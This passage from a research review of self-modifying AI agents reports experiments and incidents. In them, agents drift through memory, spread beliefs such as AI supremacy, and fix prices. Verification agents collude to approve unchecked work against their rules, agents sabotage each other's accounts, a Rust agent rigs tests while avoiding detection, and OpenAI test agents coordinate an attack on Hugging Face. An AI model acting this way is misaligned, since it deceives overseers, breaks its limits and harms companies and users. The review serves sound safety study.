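McAvoy and colleagues then let higher-earning rules spread through a population. The outcome depended on how many chances players had to revise their strategies before selection acted on the rules. With fewer than about 20 chances, selfish learning won. With somewhat more, whichever rule was common enough at the start won. After about 60, the fairness rule took over even if only one player in a thousand used it at first, and in this sense selfish learning is evolutionarily unstable.

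The result has limits. Selfish learning can survive in some games where two selfish learners already reach an efficient, though perhaps unfair, outcome. McAvoy and colleagues tested only a few alternatives, so another rule might displace theirs. A self-modifying agent that can replace its learning rule as easily as its strategy may also judge the rule after a handful of interactions, and selfish learning does best over so short a period.

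### Steering an agent through its memory

LOLA calculates how a network's parameters will change, but an LLM agent with fixed weights changes mainly through what it writes in its memory and instructions. Another party can still steer such an agent by influencing what it records, for example by rewarding behaviour that the party wants to see again.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, observed something close to this when a customer-service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 simulated requests. After every ten rounds, they measured how often the agent acted unsafely on ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then suddenly became much worse. In the preceding ten rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn good ratings and began to act on that. A real customer could retrain an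 agent this way on purpose, though the simulated one wasn't trying to.

In a larger test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave a model a memory of past actions and their ratings, then a request for which the previously successful action was wrong. A medical agent, for instance, reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Strong models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the misleading pattern in more than 60% of cases. Without the memory, none of the seven models did so in any case. The researchers designed the memories to mislead, so these figures show how far memory can sway a model but are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

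### Drift without an adversary

An agent's standards can slip through ordinary experience, without anyone planting a misleading one. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and summarise the strategies it had learned. They then asked it for harmful code, with and without showing it those notes. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights had not changed, and the repair tasks were unrelated to harmful code.

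Training on self-made data had a similar effect. In the Absolute Zero system, a model invents coding problems and trains itself by solving them. Every version the researchers examined scored lower on safety tests after this training. When they trained two models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps, the models' safety declined gradually, whereas the customer-service agent's collapsed suddenly. A partner that checked the agent occasionally might notice a gradual decline in time but could easily miss a collapse between checks.

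A group can also become less safe even when none of its models change. Shao and colleagues used the program AFlow to improve how several calls to one model worked together on coding tasks. After 20 rounds, the best arrangement produced three answers independently and had the model select or combine them. The rate of refusing harmful requests had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though the arrangement looked harmless. The selection step favored detailed answers, and working malware is more detailed than a harmless imitation.

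Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still well below the original 99.4%. Further safety training raised one self-trained model's score on a safety test from 59.5% to 62.75%. Most of these experiments used single agents. All used models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones may resist these changes better.

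### Groups cut off from correction

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a stronger claim, that a society of agents cannot keep improving itself, remain isolated from people and stay safe all at once. They represent safe behaviour by an ideal distribution π*, which gives each possible output the probability it would have under human standards. The agents' state at round t is Θₜ. If the group trains only on its own output, its next state depends on its present state and on nothing else that carries information about π*. A standard result of information theory then gives

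I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ),

where I measures how much the agents' state reveals about human standards. Isolated agents can lose that information but cannot recover it.

Wang, Li and colleagues also describe how the loss might happen. Suppose the group trains on N of its own outputs in each round, and each output has probability p of containing some rare but important behaviour, such as refusing an unusual kind of request. The chance that the behaviour is absent from the whole batch is (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a thousand and N is a thousand, that chance is about 37%. When the behaviour is absent, nothing in that round trains the agents to keep it. If it becomes rarer as a result, it is even more likely to be absent from the next batch.

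This doesn't prove that safety must decline, because the inequality allows the information to stay the same. The argument for a decline assumes that behaviour fades when it is missing from the training data, and that some safe behaviour becomes rare enough to drop out of it. Both assumptions are plausible, but a group could avoid the problem by keeping a fixed set of safety examples from the beginning and training on them every round. This would preserve some of the original information from people without adding any more.

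Small-scale experiments are consistent with the theory. Wang, Li and colleagues let agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small model, evolve for 20 rounds in two ways. In the first, one agent wrote questions and another learned to answer them through reinforcement learning. In the second, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. The researchers then attacked the agents with 50 harmful requests designed to get past their safeguards and tested them on questions that invite common misconceptions. In the first system, the average harmfulness of responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, so the safeguards were already weak at the start. In the second system, resistance to attack declined more slowly but truthfulness fell faster, perhaps because the agents repeated each other's errors. Wang, Li and colleagues proposed outside reviewers, periodic resets and fresh data from people,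 but did not test these remedies.

They also collected examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined and wrote doctrine for it. Another proposed replacing English with a compact language of 256 symbols, and others offered improvements. These posts show that agents readily take up each other's ideas, but they are weak evidence of drift in the agents' values. Nobody measured the same agents' values beforehand, and the agents who wrote religious doctrine may just have been playing along.

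### Ideas that spread from agent to agent

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, ran a controlled experiment on ideas that lead the agents adopting them to pass them on. They had six agents work on a shared coding project and gave one of them a belief to spread by private message. Some beliefs were mostly harmless, such as a devotion to whales, and others were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over people. To help the belief spread, a language model repeatedly rewrote the first agent's instructions, and the researchers kept the versions that spread the belief best. They counted another agent as converted only if its memory file clearly advocated the belief at the end.

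The harmless beliefs spread among most of the models tested. Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents based on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those based on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Some Gemini agents that adopted this belief wrote scripts to preserve it and discussed "purging" colleagues who had not adopted it. Seriously harmful actions were rare. When the first agent could reach only one other agent, which had to pass the belief on to the rest, far fewer agents adopted it.

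In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and afterwards remembered nothing of the conversation except what they had written in their files. The researchers tracked beliefs through up to ten such meetings. If each meeting converts the other agent with probability p, a belief keeps spreading when each convert meets more than 1/p new agents. If p is 16%, each convert must meet at least seven.

Many beliefs changed as agents passed them on in their own words and mixed them with their existing instructions to be helpful. A message about American dominance became one about depending on a particular kind of computer and operating system, and one about AI rights was reduced to a promise to treat the next agent as real. The weakened versions spread as well as the originals. The beliefs that survived intact usually included instructions to copy part of the text word for word.

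In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, suggests that ambitious goals may spread best in large groups of agents, because an agent that needs more resources has more reason to recruit others. He calls this speculative, and notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept to a narrow goal. The experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues are some evidence against his worry, because harmful and ambitious beliefs spread less easily than harmless ones and tended to soften as they spread. However, the researchers told the first agent to spread the belief in every case, so they did not test whether ambition itself makes agents try harder to recruit.

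Adding a short warning about such ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost immune to them. In August 2026, Papadopoulos and colleagues considered the risk real but limited for now. In October, *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) argued that auditing an agent's memory, or switching it off, is not enough. A warning also helps only while it stays in place, and an agent that edits its own instructions could delete it.

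### Influence that nobody can read

Warning an agent against suspicious ideas may be useless if the influence is invisible in the text. Weckbecker and colleagues studied this possibility in 2026. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues' description of that work, an affected agent can shift the dispositions of agents it talks to without either side noticing. Anderson thinks such influence would be much harder to filter or monitor than an openly stated belief.

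The study builds on an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) defines it as the transfer of a behaviour or bias between two models that were initially identical. For example, researchers tell a model that it loves owls and have it produce lists of random numbers. They then train a copy of the original model on the numbers, and the copy becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, even though a person who reads the lists finds nothing about owls.

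So far the effect is unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the usual method transferred a meaningful bias in only one of four models, though a stronger method worked better. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that small changes to the surrounding text could greatly change the size of the effect. Both papers studied models trained on another model's output, so their results don't show how well a bias passes between agents that only talk. The results are more relevant to agents that retrain themselves on conversations with others, especially when the others are copies of the same model.

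### The same instruction, opposite effects

Even an openly written instruction can change a group in unexpected ways. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports 1,584 simulations of groups of language-model agents. The first study varied how many agents in a group of ten were instructed to behave ethically, and scored each group on an index of harmful collective behaviour. Having more agents with these instructions lowered the score by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese.

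The second study covered 16 languages. The instructions reduced harmful group behaviour in eight and had no effect or made it worse in the other eight. Fukui suggests that agents pick up habits of deference and consensus from the text in each language, so an instruction to be considerate may lead them to protect group harmony and suppress dissent. When he told agents to act as individuals, at least 84% still conformed.

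The English result held in all three model families that Fukui tried, but the Japanese reversal appeared only in some models and had weaker statistical support (p = 0.038), so it may reflect particular models more than the language. The agents did not write these instructions themselves, although many self-modifying agents do write their own. Still, an agent that adds a line about ethics to its prompt can't assume that its group will behave better.

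### Drift or a change the agent would endorse

An agent would welcome some unplanned changes, such as learning that a customer dislikes phone calls and starting to write instead. One way to distinguish these from harmful changes is to use the test that the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues applies to a successor. That agent scores the future with the goals it has before the change. A change passes if the agent's earlier version, knowing how the later one will behave, would approve. Harmful drift is a change that would fail this test but happens anyway because nobody applied it.

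The agent's earlier version has to judge the change, because the later version is likely to approve of whatever happened. An agent converted to AI supremacy does not object to its conversion. The customer-service agent's earlier version would presumably have rejected a policy of granting unreasonable refunds, since it was supposed to serve the company as well as its customers.

The judgement also depends on what the judge knows. In the extortion example, B's earlier version might approve of learning to cooperate, because doing so raises B's earnings from 1 to 1.2. But if it knew that A had adjusted its behaviour to leave B as little as possible, it might hold out for an equal share, as people did against the extortionate program.

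None of these experiments measured whether an agent would have endorsed its changes in advance. Both Shao and colleagues and Wang, Li and colleagues compared agents with outside standards of safety. But an agent with bad goals could become safer in a way that its earlier version would have resisted, and a safe agent could endorse a change that its users would not. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured only whether agents had taken up a belief, using their memory files or their answers to questions.

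Researchers could test this directly by keeping a copy of the agent from before the change, showing it how the later version behaves and how the change came about, and asking whether it approves. This would be easy to add to the experiments with pairs of agents, where every newly met agent starts as a clean copy. The answers would need careful interpretation, since a model's stated approval can depend on how the question is worded and may not match how it would act.

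An agent deciding whether to trust another needs to know more than whether the other would endorse its own changes. Suppose A promises B that it will cooperate until Friday, then changes on Tuesday and breaks that promise. B suffers the same loss whether A drifted or would have endorsed the change. B therefore needs to know how much A could change before Friday, which depends partly on which agents A meets before then.

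## How collusion arises among agents

Agents that adapt to each other can also end up colluding, through open agreement, tacit adjustment or parallel choice. In open agreement, the agents discuss a plan and accept it. In tacit adjustment, no agent proposes a plan, but each responds to its rewards and to what the others visibly do until the arrangement is stable. In parallel choice, agents built on the same model make the same decision because they reason in the same way, without reacting to each other.

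Someone who sees two shops charging the same high price can't tell whether the agents agreed on it explicitly, adjusted to each other tacitly, or chose it in parallel. The difference matters for prevention, because cutting off the agents' private messages could stop an explicit agreement but not the other two.

### Why a high price can last

Economists often model price competition with the Bertrand game, in which each firm sets a price and customers then choose what to buy. If the products are identical, the cheaper firm gets all the customers, so the firms undercut each other until the price is barely above cost. If the products differ slightly, a firm keeps some customers even when its rival is cheaper. The competitive price is then the Nash equilibrium of a single round, at which neither firm could earn more by changing only its own price.

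Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used a version in which each unit costs 1 to supply and firm 1 sells

q₁ = 100·x₁/(x₁ + x₂ + 1), where x₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) and x₂ = e^(4(2 − p₂)).

p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm. Firm 1's profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁. These formulas give the following profits.

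| | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both compete** | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| **Both keep the price high** | 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| **Firm 1 undercuts** | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. Two separate firms would also like to charge this, but each is tempted to undercut the other, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Repetition can remove the temptation. Suppose each firm charges 1.92 until the other undercuts it, then charges 1.47 for good. Undercutting gains a firm about 7 once and costs it about 11 in every later period, so it isn't profitable if the chance of another period is at least about 39%. A price war of only a few periods can also deter undercutting if the firms care about the future.

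### Algorithms that learned to punish

In 2020, the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed that software can discover this logic by itself. They used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts that the algorithms, which had only their own past payoffs to go on, learned to charge more than the competitive price in a two-firm Bertrand game. When one cut its price, the other punished the cut, though nobody had programmed it to, and then both returned to the high price.

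A finding from the German petrol market fits this explanation. *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that in local markets with two firms, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

Agents can also keep profits high if they are all reluctant to compete. In one study, trading bots stuck to cautious trades even when aggressive ones looked more profitable, which the researchers called "artificial stupidity". Itay Goldstein, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune that this worked out well for the bots in the long run.

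Q-learning has practical weaknesses that made some economists doubt whether such collusion would occur in real markets. Fish and colleagues point out that these algorithms need long and costly training, and that competitors can easily exploit them. According to *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), their collusion also breaks down when a new rival arrives, because each algorithm has fitted its strategy to the rival it trained with.

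### Language models that rewrite their own plans

Fish and colleagues replaced the Q-learners with agents based on GPT-4, which needed no training for the task. Two agents set prices for 300 periods. Each period, an agent saw the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. It then wrote new plans and insights and chose a price. The agents could not exchange messages, and their instructions did not mention cooperation or that the competitor was also an AI.

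The researchers ran the game 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the second added that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but they were considerably higher with the first, and total profits came close to a monopolist's. When the researchers asked them, the agents given the first set also knew that lower prices sell more, so the wording probably changed what they paid attention to. In later tests, the newer model GPT-5.2 also kept prices high, as did pairs of agents that used different algorithms.

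Fish and colleagues tested whether the agents' notes influenced their prices by resetting the runs to an early period and replacing one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. That agent then charged substantially more. The experiment shows that planning to avoid a price war can raise prices, but only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned one, so it is unclear how much of the original effect this explains. Agents also tended to cut their prices after a rival did, and this response faded over several periods, much as it had with the Q-learners.

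Agents can divide a market instead of fixing a price. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Lin and co-authors in which language-model firms with lasting memory specialised in different products without communicating directly.

### With and without a private channel

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested open agreement and tacit adjustment in the same Bertrand game. Between three and eight agents played, each aiming to maximise its own profit, and all paid the same wholesale price of 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

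Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents, but they could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, and they matched those prices to the penny. This is somewhat surprising, because theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion becomes harder as the number of firms grows.

The evidence for collusion is stronger in the first version, where the agents put their agreement in writing. Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, since competing firms with the same costs would also charge the same price. Judging collusion from prices requires knowing how far they were above the competitive level, but Anthropic gives neither the prices nor the number of runs.

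The matching may also have arisen partly because the agents independently made the same choice. Anthropic discusses the experiment as an example of how alike its agents are. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of their work the same name. Similarity doesn't always help agents cooperate, though. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Anthropic's agents all defected at the same time.

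Sharing a model can make two sellers more likely to both favour high prices. Suppose half of all available models lean towards high prices. Two shops that choose their models independently will both get such a model a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if they use the same model, even if neither agent ever looks at the other's price. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, analyse this situation theoretically, using a single "propensity" parameter to represent the bias that both sellers' agents inherit from one model.

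Parallel choice also makes pricing experiments harder to interpret. Cahyono ran the pricing game from Fish and colleagues with agents based on GPT-6 Luna to learn whether collusion would continue after its cause was gone. The test was unusable because new agents did not start out behaving competitively, so researchers could not distinguish a lasting agreement from what the agents were already inclined to do.

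### Cartels in a chat

Open agreements are easier to recognise, but the instructions may have encouraged them. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, sellers in a simulated auction repeatedly used an optional chat to form cartels. One seller proposed, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". Another language model, OpenAI's o3, read the logs and rated each game for illegality from 0 to 10. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19% with Grok 3 Beta to 75% with Grok 4.

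The prompt did not tell the sellers to collude, but it gave them a single goal, maximising total profit, and described each one as a pure execution algorithm. That role implies that legal and ethical limits are someone else's concern. The results therefore show that models will fix prices when only profit counts, but they are a poor guide to what an agent would do for a company that had also told it to obey the law.

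Agents can also hide messages from observers, so a log with no visible agreement does not prove that there was none.

### Approving each other's work

Collusion can also defeat the checks that people rely on. *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) studied pairs of agents that had to verify each other's work over ten episodes. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens in each episode.

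1. Each agent completes a task of its own, which produces a log of everything it did with its tools.
2. The agents exchange messages in five rounds, with a limit of 200 characters per message.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow it to accept only if it has received the complete log.
4. Both agents receive 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was actually correct. Each then writes a private reflection, which it can read in later episodes.

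The logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and five messages can carry only about 1,000, so the complete log never arrives and the rules always require both agents to reject. Shi, Zhang and Yang count an episode as collusive if both accept. Across ten models, both accepted at least once in 93.6% of the ten-episode interactions, though never in the first episode.

The agents came to collude in different ways. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports that pairs based on Gemini 3.7 Flash openly agreed to accept in 90% of trials. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent usually accepted first, and the other followed after the pair earned the reward (tacit adjustment, 62.5%). With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents usually decided separately to ignore the rule (parallel choice, 68%).

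The design gives the agents a strong reason to break the rule. In Luo and colleagues' version of the game, the other agent's work is correct about 87% of the time, so accepting it without the log earns an average of 8.7 points per verdict, while rejecting it earns 1.3. An agent that follows the rule is repeatedly told that its verdict was wrong. The incentive grows as agents become more accurate, because at 99% accuracy accepting would earn an average of 9.9 points and rejecting 0.1.

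This also makes the game unlike price-fixing. A firm in a cartel can gain by undercutting its partner, so the cartel needs a way to deter undercutting. In the game, each agent earns more by accepting whatever the other does, and two agents that broke the rule independently would look the same as two that had conspired. The experiment is good evidence that experience can make agents less likely to follow a rule, but it is weaker evidence that the agents were cooperating, except where they openly agreed.

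Reward doesn't seem to fully explain the collusion, however. Rzeczpospolita reports that when the researchers rewarded agents just for accepting, collusion between Gemini agents fell from 72% to zero. According to the newspaper, the agents broke the rule only when they could justify it as a way to judge the work accurately. If so, they may have been resolving a conflict between instructions to judge correctly and to require a log that could not arrive.

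In their private reflections, the agents weakened the rule, in effect rewriting one of their own instructions. One agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and then accepted. Luo and colleagues examined the published records and found that 98 of 100 agents based on Qwen3.6 had relaxed the rule in writing before they first accepted without the log. After such a reflection, an agent that had been rejecting accepted next time in 63.8% of cases, compared with 11.4% after other reflections. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%.

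### Offers of an unfair advantage

In these experiments, the agents could collude using means they already had. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether an agent would accept a new means of colluding when it was free to refuse. They offered agents in four-player games either a secret channel to one other player or secret strategic hints to share with that player. In the standard offer, they told the agent that the tool was secret and unfair to the others. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

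They mainly measure collusion by the decision to accept the tool, before anyone has used it or been harmed by it. They also apply a definition based on results, under which a pair colludes if the tool leaves its members better off and the other players worse off.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, refused every standard offer but often accepted when the description was neutral and didn't mention the unfairness. The table shows how often five of the larger models accepted the secret channel.

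| | Described as unfair | Neutral description | With ethical concerns raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | 0% | 58% | 0% |

Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the explicitly unfair offer and accepted the neutral one. These refusals are little reassurance, because anyone trying to start a cartel would not label the tool as unfair.

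Collusion also requires a partner that accepts. GPT-4.1 always accepted the secret hints, but 97% of its offers went to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused them all, so only 3% led to a working alliance.

Zeng and Rudzicz let four small models continue playing with the tools. In Liar's Bar, a bluffing game, players make claims about hidden cards and the next player may challenge them. With the secret channel, the allies' challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. About 74% of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. The results with hints reveal less about what agents do by choice, because the hints in this game included an instruction not to challenge each other.

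Some models may have accepted the channel because they took the offer to be part of the game. Liar's Bar allows bluffing, and the standard offer was attributed to the game's designer, which makes using the channel look like a legitimate move. Without that attribution, GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell to 52%, though most models still accepted almost every time.

The instruction to maximise survival and points also explains part of the result for some models, but little of it for others. Without it, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14% of the time, though it still always accepted the channel. The eight models with openly available weights behaved as before.

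### Secret channels in a cooperative team

Agents in a bluffing game are supposed to compete. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) instead looked for collusion in teams whose members all had the same goal, such as assigning software tasks to the engineers best suited to them. They gave two members a secret channel, without telling them to use it improperly, and compared the team with one that had only a public channel.

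They test for collusion in two ways. The first is based on the agents' actions. An agent's regret is how much more reward it could have earned by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. The pair's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the pair. If the pair could each have earned 1 point more and the others 3 points more each, the advantage is 2. The second test uses a language model to score the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

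Adding the channel raised the pair's advantage in 11 of 19 models, but raised the message score by at least one point in only two. When Nakamura and colleagues told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, 15 models met each of these standards. They also found "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude but then often choose actions that don't favour them. Reading messages alone would overstate collusion in those cases and miss it when a pair gains an advantage without saying anything suspicious.

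An increase in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence of collusion without prompting. If the secret channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about a third of the time. A pair can also gain from innocent coordination. Nakamura and colleagues give an example of unprompted behaviour in which an agent suggests avoiding duplicate work so that the team can cover more ground. They acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to communicate.

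### Agreements that outlast a conversation

Language models can collude without modifying themselves. Self-modification could make the collusion last, because an agent can write an agreement, or a habit with the same effect, into its memory or code and act on it long after the conversation has ended.

Cahyono ran the most direct test so far, using a shorter version of the verification game with three models from 2026. Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted each other's unverified work in two episodes. Each of the 15 histories per model was then continued under several conditions, so that any difference in the results came from the conditions and not from how the collusion had begun. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards.

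| | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward continues** | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| **Reward stops without notice** | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| **Reward stops and agents are told** | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| **Reward stops, past chat deleted** | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| **Reward stops, reflections deleted** | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| **Reward stops, reasons for verdicts deleted** | 26% | 99% | 100% |
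| **Reward stops, all memory deleted** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, but once a reward had started the collusion, the agents' records of what they had done could sustain it. Each model relied on different parts of its memory, so deleting one part often had little effect.

Collusion could be more durable when agents had explicitly agreed to it. After Cahyono deleted the chat, Gemini pairs that had begun with an explicit agreement still colluded in 22 of 23 episodes, compared with 11 of 50 for pairs that had drifted into collusion without one. The agents had probably repeated the agreement elsewhere, for example in the reasons they gave for their verdicts.

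Agents also often kept accepting unverified work after losing their partner. Cahyono replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy that had no memory of earlier episodes. With the reward stopped, the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6 Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. The new agents never accepted unverified work, so talking to a colluder was not enough to make them collude. If the reward continued, however, collusion usually returned. It returned within five episodes in 69 of the 90 runs where the new agent was a different model.

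The agents that kept colluding still responded to new information. When Cahyono told them that complete logs could now be sent, they read the logs and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. They seem to have learned that a summary is good enough when nothing better is available, which is less sinister than loyalty to a partner. But it still led them to approve work against the rules after they had stopped gaining from it.

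Cahyono chose only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, so the results may overstate how persistent collusion usually is. The agents also kept a full transcript. In a small pilot where GPT-6 Luna kept only the most recent episodes in memory, collusion lasted only while some rewarded episodes were still in memory. An agent that summarises its own experience might lose the habit in the same way, or it might turn the habit into a standing instruction and keep it indefinitely. Such an instruction could also pass to successors, as the insecure coding instructions did in Roesner and Kohno's experiments.

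Writing a collusive agreement into code could let agents keep prices high even if they met only once. In the Bertrand example, a firm that undercuts earns 41.2 before its rival can react. Suppose each firm's agent installs a pricing program that the other can read, and that charges 1.92 only if the other program does the same and 1.47 otherwise. A firm that switched to undercutting would immediately face a price of 1.47 and earn at most 22.3. This is program equilibrium applied to a cartel. It depends on the same transparency that makes cooperation easier in other program games, and it fails if an agent can rewrite its program after the other has read it.

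Experiments have tested only part of this. The pricing agents in Fish and colleagues' study rewrote their plans, and the agents that checked each other's work wrote notes that changed their later verdicts. No agents in these collusion experiments edited their own code or retrained their own weights. There is fairly good evidence that agents can use memory to continue colluding from one episode to the next, although most of it comes from a single game. The case for cartels written into code still rests on theory and simple program games.

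## Conflict, truces and unauthorised coordination in 2026

Agents can also fail by fighting when they should cooperate, which is the opposite of forming a cartel. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that copies of one model had sabotaged each other because their instructions were incompatible. A month earlier, by contrast, agents at OpenAI that were supposed to work alone had organised themselves into a group of more than a thousand.

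### A war over a programming language

Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same application, each in a different programming language. The copies started with no information about each other. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times with each of several Claude models, for up to four hours per run.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down the others' programs, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. Each was trying to carry out its own instructions, which illustrates Hammond and colleagues' warning that serving a principal faithfully doesn't prevent conflict when the principals' instructions clash.

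Anthropic classed a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed to stop. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of their runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled when time ran out.

Agents that reached a truce often removed their malicious code, explained to each other that their instructions conflicted, and asked a person to step in. Some also left written apologies.

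Stronger models were not always quicker to make peace. The Mythos models often locked the others out before negotiating, and in some runs they later undid the lockout and agreed a truce. The 98% figure therefore doesn't show how much damage the agents did before the truce. Anthropic concludes that being good at a task does not make a model better at getting along with others, and that capable models can use force sooner.

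In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to decide which version of the application performed best. In one, the agent using Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". It won, and the other two gave up. The tournament was less disruptive than a lockout, but the losing agents abandoned their instructions without asking anyone. If the agents had worked for different companies, two of those companies would have lost a contest they didn't know about, under rules the winner had helped to choose.

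### Making the same choice at the same time

Anthropic's agents also did badly because they were too alike. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma mentioned earlier, they could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. Some decision theorists think that very similar agents should cooperate, because each can expect the others to choose as it does. These agents defected even though they were similar enough for that argument to apply.

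In another experiment, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,000. A single agent doing this would have been a nuisance, but because they all did it, hardly any work got done.

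Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different histories and come from different developers. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

### Agents that were meant to work alone

Most of the agents involved at OpenAI also ran on a single model, though they had many different tasks. In their case, being alike may have helped them cooperate. Two accounts of what they did came out on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's version. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research.

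The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through a specific weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag, as proof. Some of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other came from those 198.

On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents used the same store of software packages and could see the names of folders it created there, so it wrote a request for help as a folder name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research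 model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were excited to find each other. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". They called each other peers and sometimes described the group as a "swarm" or a "collective". They also quarrelled, and one complained that another agent's programs were blocking its work and that requests to pause had gone unanswered.

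About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived that had the same task as the founder but a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer then directed hundreds of other agents. METR estimates that the newcomer sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on to others.

The group also developed rules for sharing equipment, such as marking who owned a file and calling for a hold or a veto. These rules sometimes worked well. When a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file, and the owner later thanked it. But another agent gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead.

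### Risking one's own task for the group

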